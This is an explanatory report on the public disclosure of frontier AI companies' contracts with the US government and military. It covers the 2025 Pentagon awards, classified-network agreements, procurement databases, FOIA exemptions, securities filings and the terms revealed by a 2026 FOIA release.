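# Public disclosure of frontier AI companies' contracts with governments and security agencies

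## What deals are at issue, and what would disclosing one mean?

Since 2024 the frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have become suppliers to governments, above all the American one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all signed agreements with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025). Several also sell to intelligence agencies and civilian departments. The public usually learns of such an agreement from a press release that names the company and the agency and gives a large round number. The contract itself is a set of longer documents that determine what officials and soldiers may do with a model, which version they get and who controls its refusals.

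In the best-known of these press releases, dated 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, "each with a $200M ceiling", to develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". An agentic system can act as well as advise. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) gives the example of a system that books a hotel, where a chatbot could only recommend one. CDAO also said that the work would extend to warfighting, intelligence and business systems, and that it had made the awards under its own purchasing authority. The rest of the release is about the Pentagon's wider AI plans.

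The release contains no agreement numbers, durations, model names or versions, and no sum that the government had committed. It also has nothing on what military users may not do, where the models would run, or who could loosen their safeguards. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported the next day that the Pentagon did not specify which missions the programme would support. DefenseScoop, a trade news site, asked CDAO whether and how it had vetted the four models before the awards, and received a reply that opened with the release's wording about agentic workflows.

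Other documents provide some of the missing details. Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype "other transaction agreement" (OTA), which the Pentagon can make outside the ordinary federal procurement rules. OpenAI had won its award a month earlier, and HigherGov, a database of government contracts, still has the Pentagon's notice of it. The notice gives the agreement number as HQ0883-25-9-0012 and the value as $200,000,000, but lists only $1,999,998 as "obligated at time of award".

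A ceiling value is the most that an agreement may pay, while the obligated amount is the money the government has legally committed so far. For OpenAI, the obligated amount was one per cent of the ceiling. The four awards would total $800 million only if CDAO exercised every option on all of them, which, as Breaking Defense pointed out, was not guaranteed. That total already includes OpenAI's June award, so a reader who adds the June and July announcements together counts it twice and wrongly arrives at $1 billion. The length of OpenAI's agreement is also unclear from the listing, because the official notice gives an estimated completion date of July 2026 while HigherGov's own summary gives a duration of two years.

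### The deals from 2024 to 2026

Military sales began with changes to the companies' own rules. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses outright until 10 January 2024, when it rewrote its usage policies without announcing the change and kept only a narrower ban on developing or using weapons, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). Anthropic instead wrote exceptions to its general policy into its contracts with selected agencies, as it explained in *Expanding access to Claude for government* (June 2024). The exceptions allowed legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis but kept the bans on weapons design, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations.

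Meta followed in November 2024, when Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, announced that defence and national security agencies could use its Llama models. Meta's acceptable use policy still ruled out some kinds of project, as Bloomberg Law noted in *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024), so the permission seemed to conflict with a published rule. The way a company permits such use affects what outsiders can see. Anyone who saved OpenAI's old policy page could spot the change, whereas Anthropic's exceptions are in contracts, and the public has the company's summary of them.

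Many early arrangements also went through other firms. Clegg named fourteen partners that would bring Llama to agencies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS). Three days later, Anthropic and Palantir announced that intelligence and defence agencies would get Claude, Anthropic's model, inside Palantir's data platform on Amazon's cloud. Palantir already had experience with federal contracting, which gave firms of its kind a head start, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024). Meanwhile, the government was beginning to test models as well as buy them. In August 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to R&D World.

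The main civilian buyer is the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government. It lists products on a "schedule", a catalogue agencies can order from. Mathews (2025) reported in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* that xAI joined the schedule on the same day as its Pentagon award. GSA's OneGov programme also offered AI products across the government at nominal prices.

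The deals of 2026 concern classified networks. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) states that Claude had reportedly been the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. The company filed the complaint after its talks with the Pentagon broke down over two usage restrictions. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) noted in a letter to the defence secretary that xAI reached an agreement for classified systems in February. OpenAI signed its deal on 27 February. The paperwork included an amended version of the 2025 award, which became public months later in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

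The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, released on 1 May 2026, covers eight companies. It covered seven that morning, and the Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The companies are to work on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 holds information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and Level 7 is a further tier for classified data.

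The release gives no prices, and it is hard to tell from the company names what the Pentagon bought. NVIDIA is best known for chips but also publishes models, and SiliconANGLE (2026) could not establish which products the contracts covered. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run cloud services. Reflection, a start-up, had not yet released any model to the public, a point Warren raised with the Pentagon.

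| Date | Company | Agency | Type of agreement | Announced value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | None | Policy change: end of the ban on "military and warfare" | Not applicable | The Intercept |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Intelligence agencies and other government buyers | Sale through AWS marketplaces, with exceptions to the usage policy | No figure | Anthropic |
| August 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI | NIST | Research and testing agreements | No figure | R&D World |
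| 4 November 2024 | Meta | Defence and national security agencies | Permission to use a free model, mostly through contractors | No figure | Clegg |
| 7 November 2024 | Anthropic | Intelligence and defence agencies | Sale through Palantir and AWS | No figure | Anthropic and Palantir |
| June 2025 | OpenAI | CDAO | Prototype OTA | $200 million ceiling, $1,999,998 obligated | HigherGov |
| 14 July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, xAI | CDAO | Prototype agreements | $200 million ceiling each | CDAO |
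| 14 July 2025 | xAI | GSA | Schedule listing | No figure | Mathews |
| 2025 | Anthropic and others | GSA | OneGov agreements (GSA ended Anthropic's in early 2026) | Nominal prices | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | xAI | Pentagon | Agreement for classified systems | No figure | Warren |
| 27 February 2026 | OpenAI | Pentagon | Amended 2025 award, for classified networks | No new figure | The Intercept |
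| 1 May 2026 | SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS, Oracle | Pentagon | Agreements for classified networks | No figure | War Department |

### The papers that make up one contract

A contract of this kind starts with a base agreement, which identifies the parties, the legal authority, the maximum value and the duration, and sets the general terms. A statement of work describes the tasks and lists what the company must deliver. Terms on how a model should behave can appear in that list as easily as under a heading about permitted use.

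Modifications are numbered, signed changes to an agreement. Each can alter the scope, the money or the terms, so the base agreement may be out of date within months. For *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), The Intercept obtained a text of modification "P00003" to OpenAI's award, with a clause about models that have "minimal refusal rates". Its reporters also had a separate document recording agreement to P00003, with signatures from both sides dated 6 February 2026. OpenAI said that it had rejected the clause and that the text was an earlier draft. A government lawyer first confirmed the text as the executed version and later withdrew the confirmation. Even with a copy of the modification and a signed page that referred to it, the reporters could not establish what was in force.

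The terms of the May 2026 agreements are similarly uncertain. Warren asked the Pentagon whether all eight companies had identical terms, and whether the language in OpenAI's agreement had changed between 28 February and 1 May.

Some of the terms may lie outside the contract, in a company policy that it incorporates by reference. When OpenAI won its 2025 award, a company official told reporters that every use had to be consistent with OpenAI's usage policies, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). The limits on the Pentagon therefore depended, at least in part, on a policy that OpenAI had rewritten seventeen months before. A reader needs to know whether the contract refers to the policy as it stood at signature or as the company amends it. The same problem arises when a contract refers to government rules. The 2026 wording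 that OpenAI has published cites a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, and OpenAI says that later changes to the directive would not loosen the contract.

A public policy can also mislead by being stricter than the contract. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids using Claude for battlefield management or weapons targeting, but it allows Anthropic to agree different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. In its complaint, Anthropic stated that it had worked with the Pentagon on such modifications, while always keeping its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In another passage, quoted in Washington Technology's *Anthropic sues over a dozen federal agencies and government leaders* (2026), Anthropic described the Pentagon as "operating under the terms of the Usage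 Policy", which presumably means the policy as modified. Someone who read only the public policy would misjudge what the Pentagon may do, and could not tell by how much.

Agencies can also buy through resellers and place separate orders under a broader agreement. In May 2026 the Department of War's *Modernizing the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced a $9.7 billion agreement for Microsoft software. Dell Federal Systems holds the agreement, so a search for contracts awarded to Microsoft could miss it. It is a blanket purchase agreement, which sets standing terms for five years. Under such an arrangement, offices place their own orders, often called task orders when they are for services, and those orders show who bought what.

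When an agency uses a model inside another firm's product, at least two contracts matter: the agency's contract with the seller and the seller's contract with the developer. Suppose an intelligence analyst uses Claude through Palantir and wants to know whether a certain search is allowed. Anthropic's policy covers customers who come through cloud providers and resellers, so it applies unless an exception overrides it. Any exception might be in the agency's contract with Palantir, in Palantir's contract with Anthropic, or in a later modification of either. The order may further narrow the permitted work. An analyst who reads only one of these documents could therefore reach the wrong answer.

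### Four levels of disclosure

Calling a deal "public" can mean very different things, and it helps to separate four levels.

The most basic level of disclosure covers a contract's existence and price, which means the parties, the date, the agreement number, the maximum value and the obligated amount. The June 2025 notice for OpenAI includes all of these, while the May 2026 release includes only the parties and the date.

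Purpose and scope includes the tasks the model will be used for, the offices that will use it and the networks it will run on. Official statements often describe these in language too broad to exclude anything, such as "a variety of mission areas". The May 2026 release is more specific about networks but hardly more specific about tasks, since "warfighting, intelligence, and enterprise operations" covers most of what a defence department does.

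Usage restrictions are terms that forbid or limit particular uses. The May 2026 release covers them in only three words, "lawful operational use". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces two paragraphs of contract wording, which let the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes" subject to stated limits on autonomous weapons, surveillance and domestic law enforcement. It also reproduces two sentences on surveillance that the parties added within days.

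Model-access terms determine which version of a model the government gets, where it runs, who holds the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), who sets the safeguards and who sees the records of use. These terms directly affect whether restrictions work. For example, a company that cannot see how its model is used has little chance of catching a breach. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026) argued that a company's red lines matter only if enforceable technical and contractual safeguards back them, and are otherwise mostly signalling.

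OpenAI's post also addressed these matters, promising a cloud-only deployment, a "safety stack" of filters and monitoring under its own control, and the involvement of OpenAI staff with security clearances. But the contract wording reproduced in the post covers only use, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's description of what the contract secures beyond that.

The levels do not come in a fixed order. OpenAI's post includes restrictions but no price, while the June 2025 notice gives the price to the dollar without listing any restrictions.

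### Four routes to the public

How a contract term became public affects how far to trust it. An agency can publish it, as CDAO and the War Department did in their releases. These official statements are usually the best evidence available on dates, names and sums, but the agency chooses what to leave out.

Companies can publish contract details themselves, and they sometimes disclose more than the agency does. Anthropic, not CDAO, announced the length and legal form of its 2025 award. OpenAI's post of 28 February 2026 remains the clearest case of a company publishing actual clauses. However, OpenAI selected those clauses, under the heading "relevant language", while defending the deal against critics. A definition or an exception elsewhere in the document could change their effect.

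Leaks tend to come early and second-hand. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that an agreement was taking shape and that the government would let the company build its own safety stack. Fortune (2026) learned this from a person at the meeting and a written summary. Altman announced the deal a few hours later, and OpenAI's post the next day confirmed the point about the safety stack. But the summary only recorded what an executive said about the contract, which is weaker evidence than the contract itself.

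The remaining route to disclosure is legal compulsion. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which entitles anyone to request agency records, and obtained more than 400 pages on the four 2025 awards and their later amendments. These pages have a value that press releases and blog posts lack, because neither the Pentagon nor the companies picked them to make a case. They were heavily redacted for military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, and as of September 2026 the only document among them concerning classified networks was OpenAI's.

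Lawsuits also reveal contract terms, but selectively, because a plaintiff decides what to plead. Anthropic's complaint put on record that the company had modified its restrictions for the Pentagon, but the complaint is best read as Anthropic's account. Congress can also ask for the terms. Senator Warren requested the full language of all eight May 2026 agreements by 20 July, in unclassified form where practicable, though a letter from a single senator does not have the force of a subpoena or a court order.

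## What does US law require to be published?

No general US law requires an agency to publish the text of its contracts. The law mostly requires agencies to publish data about them, such as the parties, the price and the dates, and anyone who wants the text has to request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The publication rules are harder to apply to other transaction agreements (OTAs), because Congress and the agencies wrote many of them with ordinary contracts and grants in mind.

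### Daily announcements and procurement databases

The Pentagon announces its larger contracts at 5 p.m. each business day. The rule, *205.303 Announcement of contract awards*, sets the threshold at $9 million, although the Department of War's contracts page still lists $7.5 million. For each award, officials must send the public affairs office the contract number and type, the value, a description of the purchase, the number of offers, the contractor's address, the place of work and the source of the funds, but they do not have to send any of the contract's clauses.

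The rule counts an award's face value, excluding unexercised options, and does not mention OTAs. Both points matter for OpenAI's $200 million award of June 2025, because the Pentagon committed only about $2 million at first. If the rest consisted of options, the award was well below the threshold and the rule did not require an announcement.

The Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS) covers much smaller deals. It holds data on unclassified contract actions above the "micro-purchase" threshold, now $15,000 for most purchases, and on later modifications that change the data. A typical record includes the parties, the dates, the money obligated, the potential value, the extent of competition and a description of a few words. It has no field for permitted uses, model versions or safeguards, and does not include the agreement.

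For other transaction agreements (OTAs), Congress has required only identifying and financial details to be published. A law of December 2021, reproduced in GovInfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, required the General Services Administration to adapt the Federal Procurement Data System to collect the participants, dates and amounts of OTAs and any follow-on agreements. It also required the Pentagon to put information on individual OTAs into "an online, public, searchable database", unless the defence secretary finds disclosure inappropriate on national security grounds.

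USAspending.gov, the government's main public website on spending, has a larger gap. In *Federal Spending Transparency* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found more than $40 billion in OTAs missing from the site. The law on what agencies must report there does not include OTAs. GAO asked Congress to add them, but Congress had not done so as of February 2026.

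The lack of contract text is also a bigger problem with an OTA than with an ordinary contract. Much of an ordinary contract consists of numbered standard clauses that anyone can look up. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) explains that OTAs do not use those standardised terms. An outsider who knows only that a company holds an OTA therefore knows very little about what the company agreed to.

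### The loss of anonymous access

In January 2025, the journalist Jack Poulson reported in *The U.S. Government silently disabled anonymous public access to billions of dollars* (2025) that FPDS no longer showed OTA details to users who had not signed in. Two helpdesk representatives separately told him the change was intentional. Anonymous access returned on the morning of 28 January, and GSA had not explained the interruption.

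The next change was permanent. GSA announced two weeks ahead, in *FPDS.gov Decommissions on February 24, 2026* (2026), that the FPDS search page would close on that date and that users would have to search on SAM.gov, the government's site for contractors and awards, with an account. GSA's *Contract Awards in SAM.gov* confirms that an account is "required to access public data", though users need no special role.

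Poulson's central claim therefore holds for the official search page, which nobody can now use anonymously. But the records are still public because anyone may open an account, and there were other ways to reach them. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Poulson found that the old system's back-end data connection still worked after the search page had closed. According to an August 2026 notice on SAM.gov, *Contract Awards Data and Searching Now in SAM.gov*, GSA planned to retire the old system's data feed by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. Commercial sites such as HigherGov also copy the records.

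GSA's bulletin suggested that people who did not want an account could use USAspending.gov instead. That is reasonable for ordinary contracts but not for OTAs, which agencies do not have to report there. The new login requirement therefore matters most for OTAs, the type of agreement the Pentagon prefers for AI.

The databases can also be wrong. According to Poulson, a security researcher named Ronald Lovelace inserted two fake $1 subawards to OpenAI to demonstrate a weakness in the system. Lovelace reported the problem to GSA's inspector general in 2025, and the entries were still there in 2026.

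### Two OpenAI agreements in the records

OpenAI's two known direct agreements with parts of the Pentagon in 2025 illustrate what the data can and cannot show. One is the CDAO award, whose official data appears in HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012* (2025). The other is a training contract with US Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks, and is detailed in HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001* (2025).

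| | CDAO award | Cyber Command award |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prototype OTA | Prototype OTA |
| Description | Prototype frontier AI for "warfighting and enterprise domains" | "AI platform training" |
| Start date | 16 June 2025 | 16 October 2025 |
| End date | 15 June 2027 (originally 15 June 2026) | 15 October 2026 |
| Value in the Pentagon's daily announcement | $200,000,000 | None required, as the award is below $9 million |
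| Potential value in the award record | $1,999,999 | $3,500,000 |
| Amount obligated | About $2 million | $3.5 million |
| Permitted uses, model version, safeguards | No information | No information |

The CDAO award record does not include the $200 million ceiling given in the announcement, so someone who searched only the database would find a $2 million deal. The record does show how long the agreement runs. The original period was one year, and the parties later extended it by another year. Breaking Defense (2025) contrasted the original period with the many years over which the Pentagon spreads other big technology contracts.

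The record is less helpful on other points. It lists Las Vegas as the place of work, whereas the announcement placed most of the work in the Washington area. Its description does not mention classified networks, although the record was last modified on 31 March 2026, a month after OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the agreement to cover them.

By March 2026, when Poulson wrote about it, the Cyber Command contract had paid OpenAI about 75 per cent more than the CDAO award. The only earlier discussion by a human that Poulson could find was a LinkedIn post by the procurement analysis company Procure.FYI. At $3.5 million, the contract was too small for the daily announcements and, as an OTA, did not have to appear on USAspending.gov.

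The login requirement probably had less to do with the record going unnoticed. The Pentagon normally withholds its award data for 90 days, so this record would have become visible in mid-January 2026. For more than a month after that, anyone who knew to look could have found it on FPDS without an account. The small sum and dull description are enough to explain why nobody did.

### OpenAI's statement about the NSA

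The contract attracted attention because of a promise OpenAI had made about its separate deal for classified networks. On 2 March 2026 OpenAI announced that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies would not use the company's services. It gave the example of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. OpenAI added that serving such agencies "would require a new agreement". The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) quotes Altman as saying it would require "a follow-on modification to our contract", which might draw much less notice than a new agreement.

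Neither of the two contract sentences that OpenAI published with the update mentions the NSA. The Intercept pointed out that outsiders need the full contract to tell whether the affirmation is binding. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, argued that a real restriction would be in the contract rather than in a tweet. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the contract contained one. (Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.) Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, promised a fuller explanation of the terms but later told a critic that she was not obliged to share contract language.

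The Cyber Command contract was already running when OpenAI made its March statement. Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency, so the contract does not contradict the statement as worded. But Cyber Command is close to the NSA, and one officer has usually led both, as Paul Nakasone did before joining OpenAI's board. A reader of the statement would not have guessed that OpenAI was already working for an organisation so close to the NSA under a separate agreement.

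The award data does not support a stronger claim. "AI platform training" sounds like lessons for staff, and the government filed the purchase under a code for IT training, but the work might also have included access to a model. The record does not show whether any NSA employee took part, or whether Cyber Command used OpenAI's models in operations. A search for NSA contracts would not settle the matter either, because SAM.gov covers only unclassified actions, and any classified contract between the NSA and OpenAI would not appear there.

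### Reports to Congress

Congress gets some information that the public does not. For the years up to 2023, the Pentagon had to send the defence committees an annual report on its prototype OTAs, including each project's participants, payments, purpose and status. The report had to be unclassified, though it could have a classified annex. This reporting requirement has lapsed. The 2021 law created another annual report, on the use of OTAs and the money involved, but does not require the Pentagon to include the same project details or publish the report.

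Under the 2025 text of the statute, the head of the contracting office must justify in writing any prototype expected to cost between $100 million and $500 million, including all options. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees, 30 days in advance, only if the expected cost exceeds $500 million. The thresholds apply to each agreement separately, so the four frontier AI awards of 2025 apparently required no notice. A follow-on production contract worth more than $100 million would require notice.

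GAO has a stronger right, because any prototype OTA that provides for more than $5 million in payments must let the head of GAO examine the records of the companies involved. GAO could therefore look into how a large frontier AI agreement works in practice, but the statute doesn't require it to.

### How a FOIA request works

A member of the public has to use FOIA to get the text of an agreement. The written request has to describe the records well enough for staff to find them, which is much easier with an agreement number from a procurement database. The agency then has 20 working days to decide whether to comply, plus ten more in "unusual circumstances", such as a need to consult another agency. If it refuses, the requester has at least 90 days to appeal within the agency, which has another 20 working days to rule on the appeal.

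Agencies often miss these deadlines, and the requester can then go straight to federal court, as The Intercept did to obtain the 2025 agreements. The agency must justify what it withholds, usually in an index that lists each document and the exemption claimed. Judges decide for themselves whether the withholding is justified and may read the documents in private, though they tend to defer to officials on national security. The agency commonly releases pages in batches while the case continues.

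If only parts of a document are exempt, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from them and mark which exemption justifies each deletion. Under a 1987 executive order, an agency must generally notify the company that supplied confidential business information before releasing it, and allow the company to object. If the agency decides to release the information anyway, the company can sue to stop it.

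Requests for records can still produce nothing useful. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages* describes a request about a $109,490 payment to Ask Sage, which provides generative AI services to the military. The procurement record gave only a title, "Generative AI Acquisition Accelerator". Although the work was unclassified, the Air Force released fully redacted pages.

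### The exemptions that matter for AI contracts

Four of FOIA's nine exemptions are especially relevant. Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. The agency has to show that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, so marking a record as secret is not enough. An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if the answer would reveal a secret.

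FOIA's Exemption 3 lets agencies withhold information that another statute protects. A 1959 law, for instance, allows the NSA to withhold almost anything about its activities. A FOIA request to the NSA is therefore a poor way to check OpenAI's March statement.

Exemption 5 protects internal deliberation, including drafts, legal advice and staff recommendations. It could cover a Pentagon memo on whether to accept a company's restrictions. It is unlikely to cover a signed contract, because the contract records a final decision and the government has already shared it with an outside party.

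Companies rely most on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Until 2019, courts generally asked whether release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a case about a newspaper's request for figures on how much each store took in food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is always necessary. Three justices would have kept a requirement to show genuine harm.

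The ruling makes it easier to withhold the commercial parts of an AI contract, such as prices or technical details, because a company no longer has to prove that a rival would profit from them. But since 2016 FOIA has separately required agencies to foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects in order to withhold information, and lower courts have disagreed about how much of the old test this preserves. A company also cannot claim to keep private what it has already published, such as the clauses OpenAI posted in February and March 2026.

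Exemption 4 also applies only to information "obtained from a person" outside the government. In 2010 a federal appeals court in New York refused to apply it to records of the Federal Reserve's emergency loans, because the Fed had generated that information itself. By that reasoning, a usage restriction written by Pentagon lawyers should be harder to withhold than one that came from the company. But most contract terms are negotiated, and it can be hard to establish who supplied which words.

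The OTA statute also protects some submissions from compelled release under FOIA for five years after the Pentagon receives them. It covers proposals and their supporting documents, as well as business plans and technical information submitted in confidence, if they were submitted in a process that could lead to an award, whether or not the process was competitive. The Pentagon's list of laws that qualify under Exemption 3, *DoD Exemption 3 Statutes* (2017), includes this provision under its old number. A proposal that the Pentagon received in spring 2025 would be protected until spring 2030, when the models it describes will be long out of date.

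The provision does not list signed agreements among the documents it protects, so it does not give the Pentagon a general right to withhold them. But an OTA can attach the company's proposal or refer to it for details of the work. In ordinary defence contracting, a similar protection for proposals ends once the contract incorporates them, but the OTA provision has no such exception. If a company describes its safeguards only in its proposal, the Pentagon could therefore release the agreement and withhold that description.

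### AI use-case inventories

Civilian agencies also have to publish lists of how they use AI. A 2020 executive order began the practice, Congress made it law in 2022, and the White House budget office issues the instructions. Each list typically includes the name and purpose of each use, its stage of development, and whether it could significantly affect people's rights or safety.

For purchased systems, the 2024 instructions also asked for the contract's identification number, which lets a reader start from a particular use, such as summarising medical records, and look up the purchase behind it. The inventories describe what an agency does with a system, but not the terms the seller agreed to. The level of detail depends on how carefully each agency fills in the form.

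The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish inventories of this kind. The military keeps its own inventories secret, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center, a legal research institute. The report puts the number of military AI projects in reported unclassified spending at more than 800 as of 2023. Defence bodies with intelligence missions can also classify some or all of their AI spending. The public can therefore learn more about a health department's chatbot than about the systems used to choose military targets.

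### Securities filings

Securities law also requires disclosure, but its purpose is to inform investors. Companies that sell shares to the public must describe their business and main risks, and file certain material contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A listed company must generally report a new material agreement outside the ordinary course of its business within four business days. Privately held companies have no comparable duty, so frontier AI start-ups have long been able to sign government contracts without reporting them to the SEC.

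Even listed companies rarely have to publish their AI contracts with agencies. Selling access to models is an AI company's ordinary business, and a company normally has to file an ordinary sales contract only if its business depends substantially on that contract. Anthropic's 2025 award was worth at most $100 million a year. That is about 0.5% of the company's projected annual revenue, which a *Financial Times* report cited by Poulson put at $19 billion in March 2026. A company that has to file a contract may still redact terms that are not material and that it treats as confidential.

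Accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides at least a tenth of its revenue, and they count the whole federal government as one customer. This could eventually reveal how much an AI company depends on sales to the government, but not which agencies were buying or on what terms.

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its planned share sale, became public on 26 October 2026. Investors can sue over material errors or omissions in it, which makes it a more reliable source than a company blog post. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300 pages. Among these risks, Anthropic warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay or abandon purchases.

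Reuters had seen the prospectus earlier that month. Its report, published by Business Standard as *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), quotes the company's warning of possible "material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the president's February order that agencies stop using its models and the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic also told investors that selling to agencies brings extra risks, including that the government's view of the company could change.

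The prospectus also describes government restrictions on Anthropic's models that were not part of any purchase. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers to make sure it complied. The department later lifted the restrictions.

Securities law thus led Anthropic to explain how a dispute with the government could hurt its shareholders, which is different from disclosing the terms on which it sells to agencies. Neither Nolan nor Business Standard reports Anthropic's government revenue or any clause from a government contract. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) draws ten main lessons from a close reading of the filing, including one about the company's roughly $800 billion in commitments for computing power, but none about government contracts.

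## What did the Pentagon's 2025 agreements say once they were released?

On 8 September 2026, The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of paperwork from the Pentagon's four frontier AI awards from 2025. The Intercept had sued for the documents under FOIA with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal group that posts them on its website. Besides selling software, the companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and to forecast the dangers of their own future models. One document also contains a request for OpenAI models that would rarely refuse an instruction. OpenAI denies having accepted that request.

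### What the release covers

The set consists of the Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments. The request asked for final, executed documents and explicitly excluded drafts. The Intercept's articles do not give the dates of the request or the lawsuit. They date all four deals to July 2025, although OpenAI's began in June.

By the time the terms were released, OpenAI's agreement had passed its original end date and the companies' products were reaching ordinary military staff. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon announced that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, its generative AI portal, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Two months earlier, Senator Warren had complained in her *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon was expanding its use of AI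 while "releasing no meaningful information about contractual guardrails".

The release has the least information about classified networks, for which The Intercept was still waiting to receive documents on contractors other than OpenAI. Anthropic never signed an amendment covering those networks, because it wanted contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons that the Pentagon would not accept.

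Yet Claude was already running on classified systems before that dispute, probably through Anthropic's 2024 partnership with Palantir. The Intercept cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". If Central Command got the models through Palantir, the terms for that use are in separate contracts that the 400 pages would not include.

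That arrangement was ending anyway. Three days after the release, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration to other models. The migration continued even though a federal judge had overturned the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation of Anthropic in August.

### What the companies agreed to do

The four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Possible applications ranged from warfighting and automated decision-making to logistics and intelligence. Almost any military prototype would fit that description, so the purpose clause adds little to the July 2025 press release, and the tasks are more informative.

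All four agreements contain an "information sharing" provision. The Pentagon may give each company benchmark datasets (test problems for measuring how well a model does military work), briefings on "operational missions and threats", and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies give feedback on the Pentagon's AI strategies and brief officials on how their models perform, how people use them or soon might, and how they expect the technology to develop.

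These exchanges are valuable to both sides. A company that knows how the Pentagon tests models can build one that does better on those tests, and a company that has seen the adoption plans has a good idea of what the Pentagon will buy next. But the same company also advises on those plans. Google's agreement explicitly commits the company to "inform" the strategy of the Pentagon and CDAO on frontier AI.

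The obvious case for this arrangement is that the developers know more about their models than any official does, but it also gives four sellers a say in their customer's strategy. CDAO had presented the awards as a way to "accelerate" the adoption of advanced AI, which gave readers little reason to expect that the suppliers would help decide how the Pentagon should adopt it.

Under the provision, the Pentagon's briefings on missions and threats are meant to inform the "development / release of technologies". The passages that The Intercept quotes do not make clear what "release" covers. It may only mean the delivery of products to the military, or it could also mean that a company should consider the briefings when it decides whether to offer a new model to the public.

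Some of the other work resembles consulting. The companies give presentations at technical meetings, and their engineers and policy experts join Pentagon staff in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through how they would respond to an imagined situation. Google was also to lead seminars on "responsible AI" and to brief the Pentagon on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries", in classified and unclassified settings. A company with a widely used AI service may see attempts at misuse that the Pentagon's own intelligence agencies do not.

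### Forecasting the risks of their own products

The companies also agreed to take part in "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict dangers that future AI models might create. The contracts justify this by saying that frontier AI companies have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear view of what is coming next. Their forecasts are supposed to help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise" and reduce the risks.

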